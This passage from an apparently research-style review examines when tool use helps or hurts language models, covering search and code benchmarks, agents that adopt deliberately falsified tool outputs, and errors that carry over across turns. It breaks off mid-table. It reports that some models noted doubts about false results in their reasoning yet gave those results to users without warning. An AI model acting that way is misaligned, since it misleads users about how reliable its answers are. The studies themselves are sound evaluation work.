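SimpleQA is well suited to tool use because each question depends on a single fact that the model may not have learned and that one good search can supply. Adding search raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 5.8% to 45.0% and GPT-4o's from 42.4% to 73.2%.

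Most of the average gain on HotpotQA comes from one system, SearchR1, which improved by 23 points. Its developers had trained it specifically to search. The other seven systems gained only 1.4 points on average. A single search is less likely to be enough for these questions.

A more capable model does not always use a tool better. GPT-5.4 got worse with search on both tasks, falling from 46.2% to 40.4% on SimpleQA and from 55.4% to 46.2% on HotpotQA. GPT-4o gained 31 points on the same SimpleQA questions, so the search tool could evidently find many of the answers. GPT-5.4's loss more likely came from when it searched or how it used the results.

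Li and colleagues also selected some questions in a way that should favour tools. For GSM8K, HotpotQA and SQuAD v2, they ran Qwen3-4B without tools and kept the 500 questions it did worst on. Even on this selection, seven of the eight systems did worse on GSM8K when they could run code. On the full set, where more problems are easy, tools would have had even less room to help.

### Current models with and without tools

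Developers of the most capable models often publish scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. R&D World (2026) and the software company Vellum compiled the following scores from the developers' own publications.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
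| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.2, the immediate successor to Fable 5.1. Vellum reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, but without a matching score for reasoning alone, we can't tell how much the tools added.

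All seven models scored 4 to 11 points higher with tools. These are strong reasoning models, so tools can help even models that do well without them. The gains tended to be smaller for models that scored higher without tools, as one would expect if those models can already do more of what the tools provide.

Tools may not account for the whole gain. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, says the model had tools including web search, web page retrieval and code execution. Its context was also condensed every 50,000 tokens, so it could use up to 3 million tokens. If the model had a smaller token budget without tools, some of the improvement could come from working for longer. Web searches could also turn up leaked answers. To limit this, Anthropic blocked known sources, used another model to check the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if the model had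 looked them up.

A model can also do better overall with tools but worse on some questions. *ReVision* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised its accuracy on all six benchmarks, but with them the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

### When a tool pays

These results all fit a simple condition. Let *a* be the share of questions that only the tool-using agent solves, and *b* the share that only reasoning alone solves. The questions that both methods solve cancel out, so if *T* is the agent's accuracy and *R* the accuracy of reasoning alone:

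*T* − *R* = *a* − *b*

A tool improves accuracy when *a* is larger than *b*, meaning the tool lets the agent solve more questions than the tool-calling procedure makes it get wrong. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, *a* was 4.7% and *b* was 38.0%, which gives the loss of 33 points. In Lin and Xu's test with 256 attempts, *a* was 15.4% and *b* was 1.8%.

Distractors can change either method's score, but when a tool adds a lot, they would have to hurt the agent much more than reasoning alone to reverse the result. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 52 points higher with Python on the MathConstraint problems, so reasoning alone would overtake it only if distractors lowered the agent's score by over 52 points more than they lowered the score for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, the two methods were within a few points of each other in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a small difference in how they handle distractors is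 enough to determine which scores higher.

Grade-school arithmetic is a poor test of whether tools help because it keeps *a* small. On clean GSM8K problems, *a* could be at most 6% to 9% for the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, since reasoning alone solved the rest. The numbers in these problems are small, so many of the remaining mistakes may not be arithmetic ones. The potential loss is much larger, since a model that solves over 90% of the problems unaided could get any of those wrong if the calling procedure goes badly. A fairer test would use questions that models often get wrong by reasoning alone because they lack something the tool can supply, such as the product of two seven-digit numbers or a fact that was not in their training data.

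## Trust in false tool results

The calculators and interpreters in the last two sections returned correct results. A tool that returns a false result can lead an agent to give up a right answer it would have reached on its own. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing 14 models with web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task and reports back).

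### Three corrupted tools

For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results to support a false answer the researchers had chosen. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, one version of the results supported a plausible false answer, Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A second supported "11", the right answer to a different question, and a third supported an invented name, Teslan Fengrave.

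The sub-agent's task was to summarise three named papers or novels. It returned five sentences on each, and the agent never saw the documents. In the plausible version, one main claim was false, for example that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses convolution instead of attention. The other version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

The code executor ran the agent's program on one of 300 single-step arithmetic problems, and the researchers then replaced every number it printed. If the true output was *o*, the agent saw:

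*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r*  or  *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

Here *s* is +1 or −1, so half the false numbers had the wrong sign. The size of the error, *p*, was between 1 and 100 in the plausible version and between 101 and 10,000 in the other version. When *p* was 50, a true output of 200 became 300, 133.3, −300 or −133.3.

The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool content in which that content appears in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

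| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible | Override, plausible | Adoption, less plausible | Override, less plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% unrelated, 36.9% invented | 6.6% unrelated, 26.8% invented |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

On average, plausible false search results displaced more than half of the answers that the models could give correctly on their own, and false code output displaced a third. The models differed a great deal.

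The sub-agent's rate is lower partly because a short summary leaves things out. Six of the models also worked with accurate sub-agent reports, and their summaries included the true headline claim only 68.1% of the time. The same six adopted the false claim 39.0% of the time, more than half as often.

### What the agents failed to check

The agents adopted invented names about three times as often as unrelated answers. An invented name is the right kind of answer to a question about a chancellor, and someone new could have taken office after the model's training ended. Agents still adopted unrelated answers in about one run in eight, even though an answer such as the number 11 can't be a chancellor.

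The average for the code executor combines a 56.3% adoption rate for plausible errors that kept the right sign with a 14.7% rate for those that reversed it. When the sign was right, agents gave up about half of the answers they could have worked out themselves. The adoption rate also varied with the type of calculation, from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms.

This suggests how a false result displaces a right answer. A model without a tool has to do the calculation, but a model with one can write a line of code and copy the output, so it may never produce its own answer to compare with the tool's. A wrong sign is often easy to see, but to notice that a logarithm is 20% too large, the model has to calculate it itself. In many overrides, the model may therefore have skipped its own calculation rather than chosen the wrong one of two answers.

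### Harder tasks and two tools at once

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with plausible errors on three harder tasks, using three to seven models for each.

| Task | Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need two to four facts) | Web search | 49.4% | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| QuALITY (questions about long documents) | Sub-agent | 40.3% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
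| GSM-Hard (word problems with large numbers) | Code executor | 72.3% | 21.5% | 21.4% |

The QuALITY result is weak evidence of misplaced trust, although it looks the most alarming. The agent saw a question with four possible answers and could learn about the document only from the sub-agent's report. Without the report it had to guess, and blind guessing would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of questions. Some of the "correct answers" that the report changed were therefore probably guesses. An agent that hasn't read a document should also usually believe a report from one that has.

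On GSM-Hard, the adoption rate was well below the 56.3% for errors with the right sign on single-step sums, even though none of the GSM-Hard errors reversed the sign. Differences in the models tested may partly explain the gap, but the word problems may also have made errors easier to spot. For example, multiplying a number of eggs by 1.37 rarely gives a whole number.

In another test, six models had to use two tools on each of 54 problems. They found a literary fact with web search or the sub-agent, looked up the matching value in a table, and ran a calculation with the code executor. Accuracy was 98.4% with search and 98.8% with the sub-agent when both tools returned correct results, but fell to 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned plausible but wrong results.

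Either error was enough to make the answer wrong. With search, agents adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If the two errors were independent, agents would avoid both in about 18% of runs, close to the measured accuracy of 19.8%. For the sub-agent, the same calculation gives 23%, and the measured accuracy was 26.2%. These estimates are rough, partly because one model rarely called both tools, but two separate chances to accept something false seem enough to explain the drop in accuracy. An agent that receives false results over many turns has more such chances.

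### The same false result from a tool or a user

Agents might trust false output because it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues compared false content from tools, users, sub-agent reports, and a section of the prompt headed "Context".

| Content | Adoption: tool | Adoption: user | Adoption: context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
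| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference for search results and sub-agent reports, but for code output, the override rate fell from 39.4% when the number came from the tool to 0.2% when it came from the user.

When the user's number was correct, the models' accuracy was only about 3 points below the 99.8% they reached with a working executor, and well above the average of about 86% they reached without any help. An incorrect number rarely misled them. Together, these results suggest that the models did the sum themselves and used the user's number as a check.

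It is less certain that the tool caused the models to stop checking. Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differ in how the exchange proceeds as well as in tool access, and the instructions may matter too. The prompt for the code executor included the instruction "use the tool to solve the problem", while the prompt without a tool included "solve the problem yourself". In the search experiment, the user and context conditions used the prompt without a tool. If the arithmetic experiment did the same, its models were told to solve the problem themselves only when the number came from the user. The two search prompts did not differ in this way, and the source hardly mattered in that experiment. Repeating the arithmetic test with the same instruction in every condition would show how much of the gap comes from the tool.

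In *MemToC*, a smaller study that changed less between conditions, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, controlling whether each tool result was true. When they presented a false value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often. The other three showed no clear change. Llama also followed true values 12 points less often, so it relied less on the values it was given in general and was not better at spotting errors. Labelling text as tool output can evidently make some models rely on it more, but not all.

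### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some agents expressed doubt about a false result in their reasoning but still gave it as their answer. In runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted false code output, one model mentioned a conflict in its final reasoning 87.9% of the time and the other 96.0%. Their final reasoning included the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively.

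The figures for other models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of its adopting code runs and GPT-5.4-nano in 13.8%, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which could leave out a passing doubt. The label covered remarks about rounding or formatting as well as suspicions that the number was wrong. Since Yang and colleagues analysed only runs that ended in adoption, the percentages don't show whether expressing a doubt makes a model more likely to resist.

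The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content included a warning that the tool's output might be unreliable. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. In Varlamov and colleagues' study, none of 120 answers that repeated a false tool result mentioned that the result conflicted with the model's earlier answer. Two annotators separately judged what an assistant should do in 100 such conflicts, and they generally preferred that it point out the disagreement.

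Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. Some of these calls may have been attempts to check the results, but the design made checking difficult. The executor applied the same error to every run for a given problem, so an agent that ran its program again got the same wrong number. The agent could have exposed the fault by having the executor compute 2 + 2. The researchers removed the right answer from search results, and further searches led to the same false answer, which would have seemed like confirmation.

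Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations just after the first code result. It distinguished almost perfectly between true results that the model accepted and false ones that it adopted. The classifier may have detected differences in how the numbers were written, since false ones might have had more decimal places, so its accuracy does not establish that the models recognised the errors.

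The problem extends beyond factual answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other called for stopping or asking, for example because two records conflicted. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

### Search results that disagree

Real search results can be misleading without anyone tampering with them. On Pham and colleagues' SealQA questions, such results halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, and the loss came almost entirely from facts that it had a chance to learn in training:

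| How often the answer changes | DeepSeek-R1, no search | DeepSeek-R1, search results in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32.9% | 15.2% |
| Over several years | 24.3% | 9.9% |
| Within a year | 6.2% | 7.8% |

This resembles the overrides in Yang and colleagues' test, but with real web pages. GPT-4.1, which used ChatGPT's built-in search, fared better. Its score fell from 21.5% to 17.7% on facts that never change but rose from 1.6% to 17.2% on the fastest-changing ones. The two models used different search systems, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was better at judging sources.

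Newer models gain much more from search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions, some from SealQA. Search raised every model's overall accuracy, by 2 to 31 points. On the SealQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 15.6% to 56.2% and GPT-5.4 from 29.7% to 54.7%. But all the questions concern fast-changing knowledge, where even DeepSeek-R1 had gained slightly, so the results don't show whether search still makes newer models miss questions about settled facts that they would otherwise get right. SealQA's 111 hardest questions also remain difficult for open models. In *Seer* (2026), a search agent built on a model with 397 billion parameters answered 31.5% of them correctly.

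Hu and colleagues also investigated why the two best models failed. They reran each failed question with only the pages that supported the right answer, and then with the other pages added back. In the most common type of failure, the model had found the evidence it needed but conflicting pages misled it.

They then built fixed sets of documents in which the right evidence was always present. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with that evidence alone, and its accuracy fell as the distractors became more deceptive:

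- **Outdated pages:** 64.6%.
- **Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question:** 55.6%.
- **The same mixture with fabricated pages and old pages given new dates:** 43.1%.
- **The same documents with their web addresses hidden:** 34.0%.

The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the addresses of true and false pages, without changing their content, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Choosing between sources this way is sensible when the dates and addresses are accurate, but it makes a model vulnerable to false ones.

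The models in this last test had no search tool and received all the documents in the prompt, so false documents can also mislead a model that reasons without tools.

### When deferring to a tool is rational

Adopting a false result can be reasonable. When asked who holds an office today, a model should usually trust a recent page over its own memory, even though the page will sometimes be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' search test, agents adopted 76.6% of plausible false answers about fast-changing facts and 59.7% of those about facts that never change. They were right to trust search more when their own knowledge was more likely to be out of date.

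The override rate is a better measure of misplaced trust because it excludes questions the model couldn't answer anyway. But a model that correctly names an office-holder may lack the information to confirm that the name is still current. Facts that never change avoid this problem, and the override rate for them was still 53.9%. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading false search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit.

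The sub-agent results also need to be separated, in this case by the papers' publication dates. The override rate was 18.8% for papers published before the models' training ended and 49.4% for later papers. But without the tool, the models could only have summarized the later papers correctly by inferring their content from the titles, and it is reasonable to give up such an inference when a report contradicts it.

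A simple calculation shows when a model should defer. Let *m* be the probability that the model's own answer is right and *t* the probability that the tool's is, and suppose their errors are independent. When the two disagree, following the tool is the better bet if the tool is more likely to be the only one that is right:

*t*(1 − *m*) > *m*(1 − *t*), which simplifies to *t* > *m*

A model that gets 85% of sums right should defer to an interpreter that is right 99.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues' agents had no warning in the prompt that the executor was faulty, so even some of their overrides were reasonable. But the result itself is also evidence. If a program adds two positive numbers and the output is negative, the output is wrong however reliable the tool has been. Agents therefore showed excessive trust most clearly when they adopted reversed signs or named the number 11 as chancellor,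 which happened at much lower rates than the headline ones.

The value of *t* also depends on how well the model uses the tool. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) asked seven models the same questions twice, instructing them to rely only on memory the first time and only on tools the second. If the two answers differed, the paper counted a tool-memory conflict. The table gives the share of all questions that produced a conflict and which answer was right.

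| Model | Conflicts | Tool right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

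When the tool and the model's memory disagreed, the tool was right two to three times as often for the first three models, but memory was right more often for the other four. A calculator doesn't become less accurate when a weaker model uses it, so these four models probably chose the wrong tool, sent it the wrong inputs or misread its output. Cheng and colleagues list such misuse as a cause of conflict, along with outdated and false tool results. Their figures for which source each model preferred are hard to use because they define "tool bias" in two incompatible ways.

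No fixed preference works in every case. Varlamov and colleagues set out four combinations and measured what four instruction-tuned models did in the three where at least one source was wrong:

| Model's own answer | Tool result | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer | n/a |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer | Kept it in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
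| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Report the conflict and give neither | Repeated the tool in 78.4% to 86.0% |

These small models followed the tool at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Their prompt made them guess when they did not know an answer, so some of the right answers they abandoned were lucky guesses. But a model weighing the tool's result against its own answer should have followed true results much more often than false ones.

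How much this trust matters for the choice between reasoning alone and using tools depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *f* be the share of false results, *A* the agent's accuracy with true results, *B* its accuracy with false ones, and *R* the accuracy of reasoning alone. Reasoning alone does better when:

*f* > (*A* − *R*) / (*A* − *B*)

In the web search tests, *A* was 94.2% and *R* about 53% for the six models that Yang and colleagues also tested with true results. An answer that adopts the false content is wrong, so *B* was at most about 25%. The threshold is therefore between 44% and 60%, so roughly half the searches would have to return plausible false answers before these models did better without search. For the code executor, *A* was 99.8%, *R* about 86% and *B* at most 60%, which gives a threshold between 14% and 35%.

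The threshold is lower for arithmetic because the models can already do most of it themselves. But a real interpreter almost never returns the wrong number for a correct program, so false output could seldom make reasoning alone the better choice for arithmetic. Search engines return false pages much more often. Models answer questions about settled facts well from memory, so the threshold for those questions would be lower than the average for this test.

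## Errors that carry over from one turn to the next

A tool result stays in the context after the turn that produced it, so one false result can influence everything an agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of a film's director, and its first search returns a page that names the wrong director. The agent then searches for that person's birthplace. The page it finds may be accurate, but it is about the wrong person, and nothing on it reveals the mistake.

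A mistake can mislead later steps in both a chain of thought and an agent's run. An agent's mistakes can also change what it reads, because it writes its own queries, while a model that reasons alone has all its evidence from the start. Agents could plausibly suffer more from errors for this reason, but most experiments on carried-over errors either involve no tools or don't compare agents with models that reason alone.

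### A worked model

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, whatever happened before. It gets ten steps in a row right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around to find the number of steps *H* at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*, for a success rate of *p* per step:

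*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If an agent succeeds at each step 98% of the time, its chance of a flawless run falls below half at 35 steps. At 99%, this happens at 69 steps, so a one-point improvement per step nearly doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

Now suppose that errors carry over, and that any error lowers the success rate of every later step to 90%. The agent reaches step *k* without an error with probability 0.98^(*k*−1), so the probability that step *k* is bad is:

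0.02 × 0.98^(*k*−1) + 0.10 × (1 − 0.98^(*k*−1)) = 0.10 − 0.08 × 0.98^(*k*−1)

Adding this up over *n* steps gives the expected number of bad steps:

0.10*n* − 4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

For ten steps the answer is 0.27, compared with 0.20 if errors don't carry over. The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. The last column of the table shows a milder case, in which one correct step restores the 98% rate.

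| Steps | Flawless runs | Bad steps, no carry-over | Bad steps, lasting carry-over | Bad steps, carry-over until the next correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The share of flawless runs is the same in all three cases, because carry-over begins only after the first error. If a task fails as soon as one step is wrong, carry-over does no additional harm. If the agent can still succeed after a mistake or two, the harm depends mostly on whether it recovers.

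The two success rates are illustrative, not measured. The model also assumes that all steps are equally hard, that a second error does no more damage than the first, and that a longer context doesn't lower accuracy by itself. It includes nothing specific to tools, so it applies equally to ten lines of written reasoning. Carry-over would favour reasoning alone only if agents took more steps, made more errors per step, or lost more accuracy after each error.

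### Errors within a chain of thought

Long chains of thought carry errors forward. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classified 484 errors that four models made on maths problems. In 89% of them, the model had adopted a false premise and reasoned consistently from it without going back to correct it. The share ranged from 80% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These figures cover only failures, so they leave out chains in which a model caught its mistake in time.

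In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B evidently recovered from many early mistakes when it continued GSM8K solutions that contained a planted miscalculation. A wrong number at the second step lowered accuracy by 14.6%, while one at the last of four steps lowered it by 51.7%. The paper attributes this difference to models becoming more committed to their reasoning as they approach the answer. A simpler explanation is that a number in the last step is usually the answer, or close to it, so the model has little opportunity to correct it.

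Models trained to reason at length may be better at recovering from failures. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that such models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

### False evidence on every turn

An agent faces an additional problem when its tools keep returning false evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, studied this case (they are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who measured the tool-use tax). Their agent could search for a page, look up text on it or give an answer, and it had at most eight steps. The loop, the prompt and the available actions were always the same. Only the text that came back from the tool changed:

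- **Clean:** the tool returned genuine evidence.
- **No evidence:** the tool withheld all evidence, so the agent had to rely on its own knowledge.
- **Shuffled:** the tool returned paragraphs from other pages instead of the ones the agent had asked for.

For arithmetic, the researchers replaced the shuffled pages with a faulty calculator that changed whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong result if the agent tried again. The HotpotQA scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

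| Task and model | Clean | No evidence | Shuffled or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

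In every row, the agent did better with no evidence than with false evidence. The calculator result comes from a pilot on 100 problems and the GPT-4o result from 100 questions, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. A better search tool raised Qwen2.5-7B's clean score on HotpotQA from 44.8 to 54.9 but left its shuffled score at 4.8.

GPT-4o's score could fall the most, since it could answer many questions from memory. Clean evidence raised its score by 13 points, and shuffled evidence lowered it by 50. If each run had either clean or shuffled evidence throughout, GPT-4o would do better with no evidence once more than 21% of its runs had shuffled evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, which could answer fewer questions from memory, the threshold would be 56%.

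### Persistent and recoverable errors

Shuffled paragraphs are an extreme test, because a real search engine rarely returns the wrong page every time. The researchers therefore tried two variations with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. In one, the agent could find only plausible distractors, pages on related topics that didn't support the answer. It scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence.

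In the other variation, the first search returned a plausible distractor, but later searches worked normally. The score was 39.1, which is 5.7 points below the clean score, so one early false result did limited damage when the agent could still find good evidence. This result is closer to the column of the worked model in which a correct step ends the carry-over.

This result also qualifies Lee and colleagues' suggestion that agents on NoisyBench fail because they build on tentative conclusions drawn from distractors. Such conclusions may well affect later steps, but here a small model usually recovered from a bad start. The NoisyBench agents had a harder task, though, because the distractors stayed in their prompts on every turn.

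### Two limits of the fallback comparison

The no-evidence condition differs from reasoning alone because the agent still had to work through the search loop or call a useless calculator. Results with the no-op tool in the tool-use-tax study showed that this can make a model far less accurate than when it reasons freely. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 on HotpotQA with no evidence also looks more like trouble with the loop than a lack of knowledge.

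The tools would probably look worse in a comparison with free reasoning, because the damage from false evidence would be larger and the benefit of clean evidence would be smaller or might vanish.

The limit of eight steps also affected the scores. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o used 7.81 steps on average, so at most 19 of its 100 runs ended before the eighth step. Some of the others probably ran out of steps without an answer. The smaller models seem to have had a similar problem on FEVER, which has three possible verdicts. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B was right only 3.1% of the time, probably because many of its runs ended without a usable verdict.

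An agent that never settles on an answer fails differently from one that adopts a false answer, the failure Yang and colleagues measured with their adoption and override rates. Failing to settle may be easier to prevent, because a program can prompt the agent to answer from memory on its last step. Chain-of-thought reasoning is less prone to this failure because it has no search to continue.

### Early anchoring and slow collapse

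The researchers describe two patterns of failure. Corrupting only the first search result did a large share of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B that corrupting every result did. They call this concentrated anchoring, because the first false result seems to set the direction for the rest of the run. GPT-4o coped well with one corrupted result, but its performance collapsed when all the results were false, which they call distributed trust collapse.

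Both labels go somewhat beyond the evidence. The anchoring result is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5-7B's good recovery from a single plausible distractor, which lowered its score by only 5.7 points. Misleading pages throughout lowered it by 35.3 points, so the first page accounted for only about a sixth of the drop. The two tests scored success differently and may have used different false pages, which could explain some of the discrepancy. For GPT-4o, "trust collapse" implies that it came to believe the false pages, but an agent that distrusted every page and kept looking for a better one would also use nearly all its steps and score close to zero.

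The researchers then tried to predict failure from the first step. They trained a simple classifier on features such as the length of the first search query, the number of hedging words, and how many words the question, the query and the returned page had in common. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the shuffled runs, it was about 0.75 for both.

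This could mean that the first step often decides the outcome, or that the classifier recognized which runs contained false evidence. It learned from a mixture of clean runs and runs with false evidence throughout, so if it could tell that the first page was false, it could infer that the later evidence would be false too. It would then predict failure correctly even if the first page had no lasting effect. When the researchers applied it to runs in which only the first result was misleading, its AUC fell to 0.516. Those runs all began with a false page, so the classifier could no longer use the difference between true and false pages to separate successes from failures.

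### Models influenced by their own mistakes

Errors can also carry over when all the evidence is correct. Sinha and colleagues tested whether seeing its own earlier mistakes makes a model more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave each model a list of common words with a number for each. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

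Qwen3-32B's chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carrying through the sum can't explain this decline.

The growing length of the context could also have caused the decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the previous answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models therefore handled long contexts better than smaller ones,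 but were no better at handling earlier mistakes.

Chain of thought gave mixed results. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still did worse after a history of errors. The Qwen3 thinking models, which had extra training in reasoning, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This was possible because all the words and numbers were still in the context, so a model could add them up again from the beginning. An agent can't work out what a search should have returned, so this resistance may not protect it from a page with false information.

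Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled it. They based these rough estimates on descriptions of the failures. An agent may repeat a failed action because it is imitating its own history or because it cannot find a better one.

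### Questions spread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model receives its instructions a little at a time. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one GSM8K problem, the user first asked how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then added in later turns how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. For comparison, the models also received everything in a single message, either as the original instruction or as a list of all the pieces.

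Across 15 models and six tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when models received a problem in pieces over several turns. When they received the same pieces as a list in one turn, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the problems accounts for little of the loss. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1 scored 91.7% with the original wording, 89.7% with the list and 70.7% over several turns. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 95.5% to 67.3%.

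The models' consistency declined more than their capability. Each model attempted every task ten times. Its 90th-percentile score, which measures how well it can do on a good run, fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after new information contradicted it.

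Another of their tests suggests that the earlier turns caused the lower scores. At the end of each conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the list without any earlier conversation. The information was the same in both cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from what was already in the context. The loss disappeared in a translation task, where each turn added new sentences to translate and a mistake in one had little effect on the next.

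These conversations contained no tool results, and their early turns were incomplete rather than false, so they are limited evidence about an agent that has the whole question from the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the loss arises from a misunderstanding between user and model, not from a lack of ability. If so, it should be smaller for an agent with clear instructions. Training can also reduce the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

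### A replication with search

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with search and some newer models. They split 750 questions that each need several facts over several turns, and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods. Search ran automatically on every turn, using everything the user had written so far, so the models did not choose their own queries. The table separates the loss caused by rewording the question from the loss caused by splitting it.

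| Condition | F1, original question | F1, several turns | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
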